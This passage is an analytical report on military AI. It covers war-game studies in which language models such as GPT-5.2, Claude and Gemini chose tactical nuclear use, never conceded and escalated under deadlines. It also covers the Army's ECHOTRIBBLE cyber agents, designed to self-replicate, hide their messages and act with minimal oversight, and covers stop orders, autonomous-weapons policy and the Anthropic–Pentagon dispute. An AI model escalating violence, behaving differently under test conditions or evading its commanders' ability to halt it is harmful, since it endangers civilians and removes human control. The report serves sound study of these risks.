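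In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how models act against an opponent that makes its own decisions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

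Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

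GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. A test without time pressure could therefore make a model look safer than it would be in machine-speed warfare. The evidence is not conclusive, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

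Payne's game also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent action. Only that model was told the action was unintended. Accidents twice took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war, although it had already chosen very severe actions itself. Opponents could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack, which would also be a problem if an automated weapon in one theatre malfunctioned.

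The games' rules may have encouraged extreme choices, because every game had a winner and a last-minute nuclear strike could secure victory. A real leader who launched such a strike might lose several cities to retaliation an hour later.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

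When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. A headquarters that asked once might therefore receive different advice from the same model if it asked again a minute later. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but not which answer was right.

#### What these experiments can show

These experiments can reveal weaknesses that buyers should test for, such as a model that becomes aggressive near a deadline or changes its advice when asked again. They cannot give the probability of a real war, because the models received only the information the researchers wrote, had to choose from fixed lists of actions, and had no staff to question them.

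The experiments also tested language models, which give advice in systems such as Maven, rather than the rule-based software that fires Patriot or Aegis missiles. They are therefore relevant to the advice a commander might receive, but not to how a missile battery would react to a false track. A turn in these games has no fixed duration, so they cannot show how a two-second response would differ from one that took half an hour. None of the experiments tested two theatres that share satellites or missile stocks.

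### Reasons to doubt a rapid spiral

Missile flight times slow an escalation spiral only if each side waits to see what an attack has hit before responding. If both sides wait, and every missile flies for 40 minutes, the 25 rounds in the model take almost 17 hours. But satellites can detect a launch long before the missile arrives. If software responded to each launch within a minute, all 25 rounds could take place before the first missile landed. Cyberattacks, jamming and short-range weapons give governments much less time to wait.

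Missile stocks set a firmer limit. If the starting level of 10 means ten missiles per salvo, and the two theatres have 500 missiles between them, the missiles would run out in the nineteenth salvo, when the rate of fire had risen less than sixfold. This would end the exchange, but only after 500 missiles had been fired. A government about to run out might also consider using nuclear weapons.

Leaders have strong reasons to keep control. The article on strategic stability notes that they usually avoid limiting their own options in a war, and that militaries want weapons that work reliably. CSIS doubts that any senior leader would leave all decisions in a crisis to an algorithm. Kempkey and colleagues note that no smaller conflict led to war between the great powers during the Cold War, and credit this partly to direct communication and to leaders having hours to decide. That history is a good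 reason to expect restraint, but less so if leaders no longer have those hours. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but admitted that it might have to reconsider if a rival did.

Better information could also calm a crisis. CSIS argues that many accounts of AI and escalation overlook this. Software that compares several sensors might identify a false alarm before anyone orders an alert, or show that an explosion in one theatre was an accident. In the model, this would weaken the link between the theatres, perhaps enough for the fighting to die down. But the same shared map could strengthen the link if it spread a false report, so the effect depends on how accurate the data are and whether people trust them.

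Nuclear forces may be harder to find than some forecasts suggest. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, even if the attacker had an AI far more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this argument but replies that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to fire.

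According to the article on strategic stability, states are likely to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. If this is right, the danger depends heavily on which targets commanders choose in a conventional war. Destroying a rival's early-warning radar might help the attacker's aircraft get through, but it would also remove information the rival needs to be sure that no nuclear attack is coming.

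## Whether commanders could contain or halt the action

Commanders control an operation if they can change what their forces attack, and how hard, while it is going on. They contain it if they keep it within limits, such as one theatre or one kind of target, even if the shooting continues there. They halt it if they stop the shooting.

Commanders can lose control of a weapon and still contain it. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and an F-15E crew shot it down as it neared the border so that it could not enter another country. The Air Force could hardly do the same for hundreds of weapons in several theatres, so commanders would then depend on a stop order.

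### The path of a stop order

To halt the action, someone has to notice that something is wrong, and someone with authority has to decide to stop. Staff then have to send the order, it has to reach every unit, and the weapons have to stop when they receive it. The halt fails if any of these steps fails.

Noticing a fault can be the slowest step in halting an action, because a fault often looks like normal operation. In a headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets a day, a mistaken strike looks at first like the others. In November 2013 a drone crashed into the Aegis cruiser *Chancellorsville* off California, injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. Claims Journal (2014) reports that the Navy's inquiry blamed a malfunctioning control system and human error. The control tower ashore had reacted slowly, and the inquiry recommended action against the captain and three of the crew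 for not doing enough to stop the drone.

The decision to halt is simple if one commander controls all the weapons. But if a false track on a shared map has set off launches in three theatres, each theatre commander can stop only their own forces, and only the Secretary of Defense or the President can order all three to stop. A government could let more people stop an attack than start one, just as firing ranges let anyone who sees a danger call a ceasefire. But if 50 officers could each halt all fire, and each did so wrongly once a year, the force would stop by mistake about once a week.

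Allies can also oppose a retaliatory attack. On 24 June 2025, soon after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran began, an Israeli military official said that Israel had intercepted two Iranian missiles. Iran's military denied firing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired by mistake. Israel prepared a large air attack in response to the missiles. Trump called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to demand that he stop it, then posted the demand online.

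Netanyahu answered that he could not cancel the strike completely. Axios' *Trump successfully pressures Israel to scale back retaliation strike in Iran* (2025) reports that Israel dropped many planned targets and struck a single radar outside Tehran. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reports that Israeli pilots received orders to halt the main attack. In *Remarks on the Situation in Israel and Iran*, Trump (2025) told reporters that the Israelis had "turned back" and "didn't do that raid", a description that omits the radar strike.

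The demand mostly worked because the aircraft had pilots who could turn round and because the two leaders could speak by telephone. If Israel's software had launched ballistic missiles within a minute of the alert, Trump would have been too late to stop the launch.

An enemy who forged a stop order could disarm a whole force with one message, so units have to check that an order is genuine before they obey it. Stricter checks take longer and make units more likely to reject a real order.

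The order then has to reach every unit. If each of 50 units has a 99 per cent chance of receiving it, there is only about a 61 per cent chance that all of them do. A second channel that is just as reliable raises this to more than 99 per cent, but only if the two fail independently. Two radio channels that use the same satellite don't, because losing the satellite would cut off both. Headquarters can ask each unit to confirm the order, which shows which units haven't replied but doesn't get the order to them.

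Units may also disagree about what they have to stop and when. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine agreed to stop attacking each other's energy facilities but published no joint text. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 26, 2025* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian official dated the halt from a statement of 25 March, while the Kremlin dated Russia's compliance from President Putin's order of 18 March. A drone strike on a power station on 20 March would have broken the halt only by the Kremlin's date. To apply such a halt, software would need an exact start time and a list of forbidden targets, which the two governments had not made public.

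### Seven strikes or sixty

The damage that follows a decision to stop depends on how fast forces are firing, how long the order takes and how many weapons are already on their way:

engagements after the decision = rate × delay + weapons already committed

Hehir notes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the 2026 war with Iran, or 1,000 a day. At that rate, a ten-minute delay in halting the strikes would allow about seven more launches. A defensive system that fires twice a second would fire 60 times during a 30-second delay.

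The number of weapons already committed depends on their flight time. In the table, every strike weapon flies for 40 minutes and every defensive interceptor for 15 seconds. These times are invented, and the totals assume that nobody can recall a weapon after launch.

| | Fired after the decision | Already in flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strikes a day, 10-minute delay | 7 | 28 | 35 |
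| 2 shots a second, 30-second delay | 60 | 30 | 90 |

For the slow, long-range strikes, most of the remaining damage comes from weapons in flight. Halving the delay would save three or four targets, while being able to recall every missile could save up to 28. For the fast defensive system, a quicker order helps more, but no person could send one quickly enough to make much difference. The system would fire 40 times in the 20 seconds an operator might take just to notice the fault.

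The action ends only when the last theatre receives the order to halt. Suppose three theatres share the 1,000 daily strikes equally. The order takes two minutes to reach the first, ten to reach the second and an hour to reach the third, where the enemy is jamming the satellite link. In that time the three launch about 17 more strikes, 14 of them from the third. Better communications in the other two would hardly change the total.

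Late fire in one theatre can also restart fighting in others, as in the escalation model, because the enemy may not believe that attacks there have stopped. Slow news led to late attacks long before radio networks. German troops in East Africa captured a town on 13 November 1918, two days after the armistice in Europe, because their commander had not yet heard of it.

### What can still turn back

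Crewed aircraft are the easiest weapons to stop. The pilot can receive an order, ask whether it is genuine and turn round with the bombs still on board, as the Israeli pilots did. Commanders can no longer stop the attack once the pilot releases a bomb, which usually lands within a minute or so.

Controllers can redirect some cruise missiles in flight, including newer versions of the American Tomahawk, which have a satellite link. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so on a 600-kilometre flight controllers have about 40 minutes to redirect it. The link has to work throughout, and someone has to notice the mistake before the missile arrives. At Minab, nobody who doubted the old data was watching the missiles and able to divert them, so a link alone would not have saved the school.

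A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, after which its warhead normally coasts along a path determined by its speed and gravity. Test missiles carry charges that can destroy them if they go off course. The United States does not put these charges on its operational nuclear missiles, partly because an enemy who learned the destruct code could destroy the missiles in flight. Commanders can therefore halt a strike with these missiles only before launch.

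When a drone loses the link to its operator, it follows instructions set in advance. It may circle and wait for the signal, fly home, land, or continue its mission. Many large drones fly a route home that the crew entered before take-off. This usually works, but in August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link during a test in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from turning back. It flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control.

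Ukrainian investigators believe the drones over Zaporizhzhia had no link. Such a drone cannot receive a stop order, so its own side would have to shoot it down. Russia claims it shot down seven of its own drones in March 2025, when Putin ordered a pause in attacks on energy facilities while they were in the air. The Kremlin's spokesman said Pantsir missile systems shot down six and a fighter jet the seventh, according to The Week's *Did Russia falsely claim it shot down 7 of its drones* (2025).

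Ukraine called the claim disinformation. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims it downed 7 own drones to uphold energy ceasefire*, Ukraine reported that Russia had sent as many as 145 drones and six missiles, and President Zelensky said that energy facilities were among the targets. The size of the attack doesn't disprove the Russian claim, because the pause covered only energy facilities, but no independent evidence supports it. Even if the claim is true, Russia had to shoot down each of the seven drones. A country that wanted to stop 145 of its own drones this way would need air defences in the right places to hit them.

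### Three minutes in a harbour

An accident in California shows that the person nearest an unmanned vessel may be able to do little to stop it. On 23 June 2025 the US Navy was towing unmanned boats out of the Channel Islands Harbor for a test when one of them capsized the support boat pulling it and threw the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident. A Navy spokesperson told the outlet that the unmanned boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

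Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The boats were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARCs, about five metres long. Crews were supposed to keep the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea. One boat's software, from the defence company L3Harris, came on in the harbour. It was set to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object, but the boat was still tied to its towboat. The GARC sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side until the towboat overturned.

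The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone. It then turned and came at him quickly, for reasons that Manson says are still unclear. The captain of another towboat steered between them, and a third boat pulled the first captain out. He escaped serious injury. The episode lasted three minutes. The distance rule was a sensible safety limit at sea, but it probably made the drone more dangerous on a short line, where the drone could not obey it.

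Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that switched off the drone's safety lock. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. Reuters cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed a mix of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software, for this accident and another a few weeks later. In the later one, a drone boat stalled during a test and a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Both explanations of the harbour accident could be true, since a mistaken command does more harm when the software accepts it without a check.

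The engineers added a clear display of each boat's mode and a physical button that blocks such commands. These fixes make an accidental start less likely, but they would help less if a captain in the water needed to stop a boat that had already started.

The drone in the harbour carried no explosives, and at the time the programme's managers were not ready to put live ammunition on an unmanned boat. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that about a year later, in July 2026, the Navy drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into an old amphibious ship during an exercise. A few days earlier, American forces had used a larger drone boat, the Corsair, in a combat attack at Bandar Abbas in Iran.

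### Software that copies itself

Cyber tools that spread are the hardest to halt, because they can keep multiplying before the order to stop arrives. If copies of a program double every half hour, one copy becomes 1,024 in five hours. An order that reaches 99 per cent of them still leaves about ten, which can start spreading again. The simple formula, in which harm grows in proportion to the delay, badly underestimates the harm in this case.

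In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some Russian ones. An American government estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. The case shows how far such software can spread, but its makers may not have cared where it went, so it is weaker evidence of how well a careful military could contain a similar tool.

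The US Army wants to build AI agents that can attack enemy networks. The Intercept revealed the project, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, after obtaining documents that the Army had given to possible contractors (Help Net Security, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, 2026). The agents would find targets on an enemy network, copy themselves to other devices there, disable or delete their targets, and then erase themselves. Operators could set triggers beforehand for what and where to attack, but according to the project's web page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight".

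Secrecy makes the agents harder to stop. They would report to the Army as seldom as possible and hide any messages they had to send, because an enemy who notices the traffic can find them. As a result, their commanders would learn little about what they were doing and have few chances to send an order. Listening more often for a stop signal would make an agent easier to halt, but it would also increase the risk of the enemy catching it.

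Experts worry that an AI agent could do damage on the way to its target. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, the head of a security company, who asked whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the enemy was using its computers, and shut the utility down. Networks cross borders, so an agent released against a headquarters in one theatre could do damage in another without any commander having ordered it.

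No public evidence shows that ECHOTRIBBLE has produced a working tool, and it was still at the prototype stage in October 2026. That month Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He was describing the agents the command uses now, and he added that the command would give them more independence as they proved reliable. His statement and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents can therefore both be accurate. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber tools, so it does not settle how much independence is acceptable for them.

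### Limits that work without an order

Because a stop order may arrive late or not at all, commanders can also set limits before launch, though every limit reduces military effect to some degree. Under the American directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits on time and place must end the engagement or request operator input.

A limit on area keeps a weapon inside a box on the map. If the box is 10 kilometres wide, a launcher that drives from its centre at 60 kilometres an hour can leave it in five minutes. A larger box catches more launchers but also contains more farms, roads and friendly units. The limit also depends on the weapon's navigation system calculating its position correctly, which an enemy can prevent by sending false signals.

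A time limit on a drone's search leaves less time for the situation on the ground to change after the commander's decision, but it also makes the drone less likely to find a target. Suppose launchers come into view at random, on average once an hour. A drone that can search for two hours has an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one, while a drone that must stop after 30 minutes has a 39 per cent chance.

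Commanders can restrict the type of target, for instance to radars that are transmitting. An enemy can then turn the radars off, or mount launchers on ordinary lorries that the weapon has to ignore. The restriction also depends on the software identifying targets correctly. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which was a permitted type of target.

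A cap on the number of shots is cruder but more dependable. With a cap of 20, the defensive system that fires twice a second would stop after ten seconds, whether or not anyone had noticed the fault. The cap is a drawback only in a large attack. If 25 missiles arrive, at least five get through unless a person raises the cap in time, and an enemy who learns the cap will send more missiles than it allows the system to shoot at.

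If drones are programmed to fly home whenever they lose contact, an enemy can defeat them with a jammer, which is much cheaper than shooting them down. Programming them to carry on prevents this, but then commanders can't call off the attack while contact is lost. A compromise is to let a drone finish an attack that a person has already approved but not start another.

Permission to strike can also be set to expire, so that each unit stops unless headquarters renews it, say every ten minutes. A unit that loses contact then stops without needing an order. At 1,000 strikes a day, a unit that lost contact just after a renewal could launch at most about seven more. The drawback is that an enemy can disarm the force by cutting the link for ten minutes, so this method suits planned attacks on distant targets much better than the defence of a ship.

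Separate authority for each theatre does the most to contain a mistake. Software in one theatre may propose a strike with another theatre's weapons, but the second theatre's commander has to approve it. If that commander's staff detect four out of five false tracks by checking their own sensors, only one in five leads to a launch from the second theatre. If they look only at the same shared map, the check adds very little. The second approval also takes time. If a targeted launcher will leave in 30 minutes and the approval takes 20, only ten minutes remain for everything else, and some launchers will escape.

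These limits can be combined. A weapon limited to a small area, a short search and two shots can do little harm even if nobody can contact it, but it is also of little use against an enemy that moves quickly. How strict the limits should be depends on the consequences of missing a target. A launcher that escapes can often be found again the next day, while a missile that gets past a ship's guns can sink the ship.

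### Why stopping can be dangerous

Halting an attack may also disable a ship's defences. American destroyers carry Tomahawks for attack and interceptors for defence in the same launch cells, and the same combat system handles both. If an operator shuts down the shared software because of a fault, the ship loses its protection as well as its ability to attack. If two missiles arrive each minute, a five-minute restart leaves ten without a response. Engineers can reduce this danger by giving attack and defence separate switches, so that a commander can stop long-range strikes and keep the ship's guns on.

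If headquarters stops all strikes while aircraft are deep in enemy territory, it also stops the attacks on the air defences around them before the crews can fly home. The crews may be safer if those attacks continue until they have left, but to people on the ground this would look like a broken promise.

Starting again has its own risks, as in the second Patriot accident of 2003, when making a battery's launchers ready caused them to fire.

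The enemy may also keep attacking. A country that halts its attacks gives its opponent time to move launchers, repair radars and fire again. It also cannot be sure whether the opponent's next launch is a late weapon, a mistake or a deliberate attack. Israel faced this problem on the morning of the ceasefire. The longer one side's stop order takes to reach all its units, the more often the other side will have to guess whether a launch was deliberate.

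#### What a stock exchange can do

Stock exchanges solve this problem by halting trading for everyone at once. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. During the flash crash of 2010, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts at the centre of the fall for five seconds. Prices there soon began to recover.

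A military that pauses alone risks giving its adversary an advantage, whereas a market circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, so no trader gains an advantage during the pause.

Circuit breakers can also fail when people anticipate them. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, and on the breaker's fourth day the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Deadlines have had a similar effect in war. Negotiators signed the armistice of 1918 shortly after five in the morning, to take effect at eleven. Some commanders kept attacking until the last minute, and by one historian's estimate more than 2,700 men died that day.

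A military could still build a circuit breaker for its own forces. If launches across theatres passed a set number within ten minutes, the software would block further launches until a person had reviewed the situation, while local defences stayed on. An opponent could trip this breaker by sending cheap decoys in one theatre before attacking in another. Keeping the number secret would make this harder, but the opponent would then have no way to tell whether a sudden pause meant restraint, a broken link or preparation for something larger.

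## Rules on human control and agreements between states

Safeguards such as a cap on shots or a second commander's approval protect people only if commanders are required to use them. American policy requires some such safeguards for weapons, and governments have made promises to one another about nuclear arms and military AI. Most of these rules deal with a single weapon or a single decision, so they are poorly suited to cases where software in one theatre proposes a strike by a ship in another.

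### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. An officer on a ship with a Phalanx gun, for example, can exercise this judgment by deciding when to switch on the gun's automatic mode. The vague wording lets one rule cover both a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

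The testing rules require testers to use realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon, and to look for unexpected behaviour. Testers must also test later software changes to check that the safety features still work. The tests should give confidence that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will end the engagement or request an operator's input. Operators must be able to see the weapon's status, which actions are left to them and how to switch functions off. In 2003, a display of this information might have warned a Patriot crew that the launchers would fire if the crew readied them.

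Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. They check the test results, the training, the legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

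This review isn't required for semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised local defences, or weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers. The deputy secretary can also waive it for an urgent military need, which a Pentagon at war could probably claim for many weapons.

These rules can allow a strike across theatres without senior review. Suppose Maven recommends using a missile from a ship under European Command to strike a launcher in the Middle East, and both commanders approve within ten seconds. The missile is exempt from the review because people chose its target, which makes it semi-autonomous. The directive doesn't apply to Maven because it is not a weapon. Ten seconds might be too short for real judgment, but no senior official has to examine the combination of software, missile and hurried approval.

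If engineers removed the two approvals, the directive would probably apply. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons and the equipment needed to use them, so the network and its missiles could count as one autonomous weapon system. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or operating environment also requires a new review. Both points are good arguments for reviewing the whole network, but an official under time pressure could reply that each part already has approval.

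The directive also excludes autonomous cyber tools and unarmed drones. It therefore doesn't cover a surveillance drone, even if an error in the drone's software leads to a strike launched from another region.

Everyone in the department must follow the directive, including the combatant commanders, who may not use a weapon outside the limits of its approval. Because the directive is a policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, but foreign governments have no comparable way to check these changes or weapons.

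### The revision that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. One stated aim was to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". No revised directive was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it, though it did publish the 2012 and 2023 versions.

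Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the department would prevent accidents if it shortened the tests. Unusually, his letter considers the countries where American forces are based. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in one of them, that country's government might close American bases or bar American aircraft from its airspace. An enemy could deliberately cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had tested too quickly. Gallego also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons stationed in their territory or passing through it, which matters most for long-range strikes between theatres. He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he had received no reply, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

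Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong reason to reject a drone that might attack their own troops, but less reason to worry about harm that falls mainly on a host country's civilians, so his argument doesn't fully answer Gallego's.

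A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This may describe how American forces conduct strikes today, but it is wrong about the directive, which also permits autonomous weapons.

#### New targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already revised its joint targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine sets out how all American forces decide what to attack, and the new edition adds a chapter on the future. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the new edition as unreleased but not classified. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

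The doctrine says that people currently start actions and software helps. The new chapter predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that fast wars and rivals' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said that the revision took several years, drew on exercises and war games, and gives more attention to reducing civilian harm.

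The chapter describes a possible future, so it doesn't authorise anyone to remove human approval now. The chapter still matters for strikes between theatres, because the doctrine covers the staff work and targeting software that the directive leaves out. If a later edition made monitoring normal practice, a commander might see a strike by another theatre's ship only as an entry on a screen, with a button to cancel it.

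### The defence bill

Congress could turn some of these policies into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft supports wider use of military AI but requires people to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

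The draft bill would put the directive's review process into law. It would also require that people be able to supervise the machines, stop them and take manual control, and that the machines keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use these records to find out whether the software misread a picture or an officer ignored its warning. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses, so that a crew in the Pacific could learn from a fault that nearly killed someone in Europe. However, the bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

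Another part of the draft, described by NOTUS, would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks unless the process includes appropriate human judgment. Unlike the directive, this would cover programs such as Maven, so it would apply to a strike that software had arranged between two theatres. But the bill doesn't explain what that judgment must involve, so an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds might still meet the requirement.

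The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The House committee's version is looser. It would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave more of the details to the department.

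By mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a common text of the bill and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that Congress would settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, which the parties also disputed. If Congress doesn't finish before its term ends in January, the bill lapses and the new Congress, in which Democrats control both chambers, has to start again.

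The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. This command would train and equip forces, but other combatant commands would use them in operations, so each theatre commander would keep authority over strikes. Vincent reports that the Pentagon needs Congress's approval to create its own planned Autonomous Warfare Command, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can establish a combatant command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. Even then, the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

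### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress was debating limits on autonomous weapons, Anthropic tried to keep one in its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require similar terms from its AI suppliers. The Vanguard USA, citing Anthropic's court filing, reports that the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

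No American law bans fully autonomous weapons, so if Anthropic had accepted the phrase "all lawful uses", the Pentagon could have used Claude in such weapons after completing its own reviews.

The Pentagon objected that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse a task in the middle of an operation. On 4 March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which stopped contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

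Two courts have reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation because it violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would perform every task the Pentagon needed, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model.

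Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. In its 13 October request for a new hearing, Anthropic similarly argues that the majority extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to almost every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the full court on 18 November to refuse the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. No decision was public by 20 November.

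The cases concern free speech and government purchasing, and neither court decided whether the United States may use autonomous weapons. A supplier's restriction binds the Pentagon only while the two have a contract, and the Pentagon can buy another model. While the contract lasts, the restriction can be effective without inspectors if the model blocks target selection. But if every theatre uses the same software, a block could also interrupt lawful work in all of them at once, which helps explain why the Pentagon objects to the restriction.

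### Agreements between states

Several kinds of international agreements and proposals could limit automated warfare. They differ in whether they are binding and whether other states could detect violations.

| Rule or proposal | Does it bind states? | Can others check it? | Does it cover weapons joined across theatres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law, the law of war | Yes | Partly, by investigating attacks afterwards | It covers each attack, but not the pace or spread of the war |
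| Possible UN rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Undecided | Probably, if the network selects and attacks targets itself |
| Political Declaration on military AI | No | No formal checks | Partly, because it includes advisory software |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | No | No | Only for a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | No known duty to use it | Each side can see whether the other answers | Possibly, if governments use it for military incidents |
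| Proposed agreement on autonomous incidents | It could, if states sign it | Partly, by watching how vehicles behave | Only if states add a rule on responses elsewhere |

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These duties apply even when the sensor, the commander and the missile are in different regions. But a lawful attack can still widen a war. For example, destroying an isolated radar might bring another country into the fighting even if it kills no civilians.

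#### The UN weapons convention

States have discussed more specific rules for over ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, experts had agreed on elements of a possible text on autonomous weapons, but not on whether the text should be binding.

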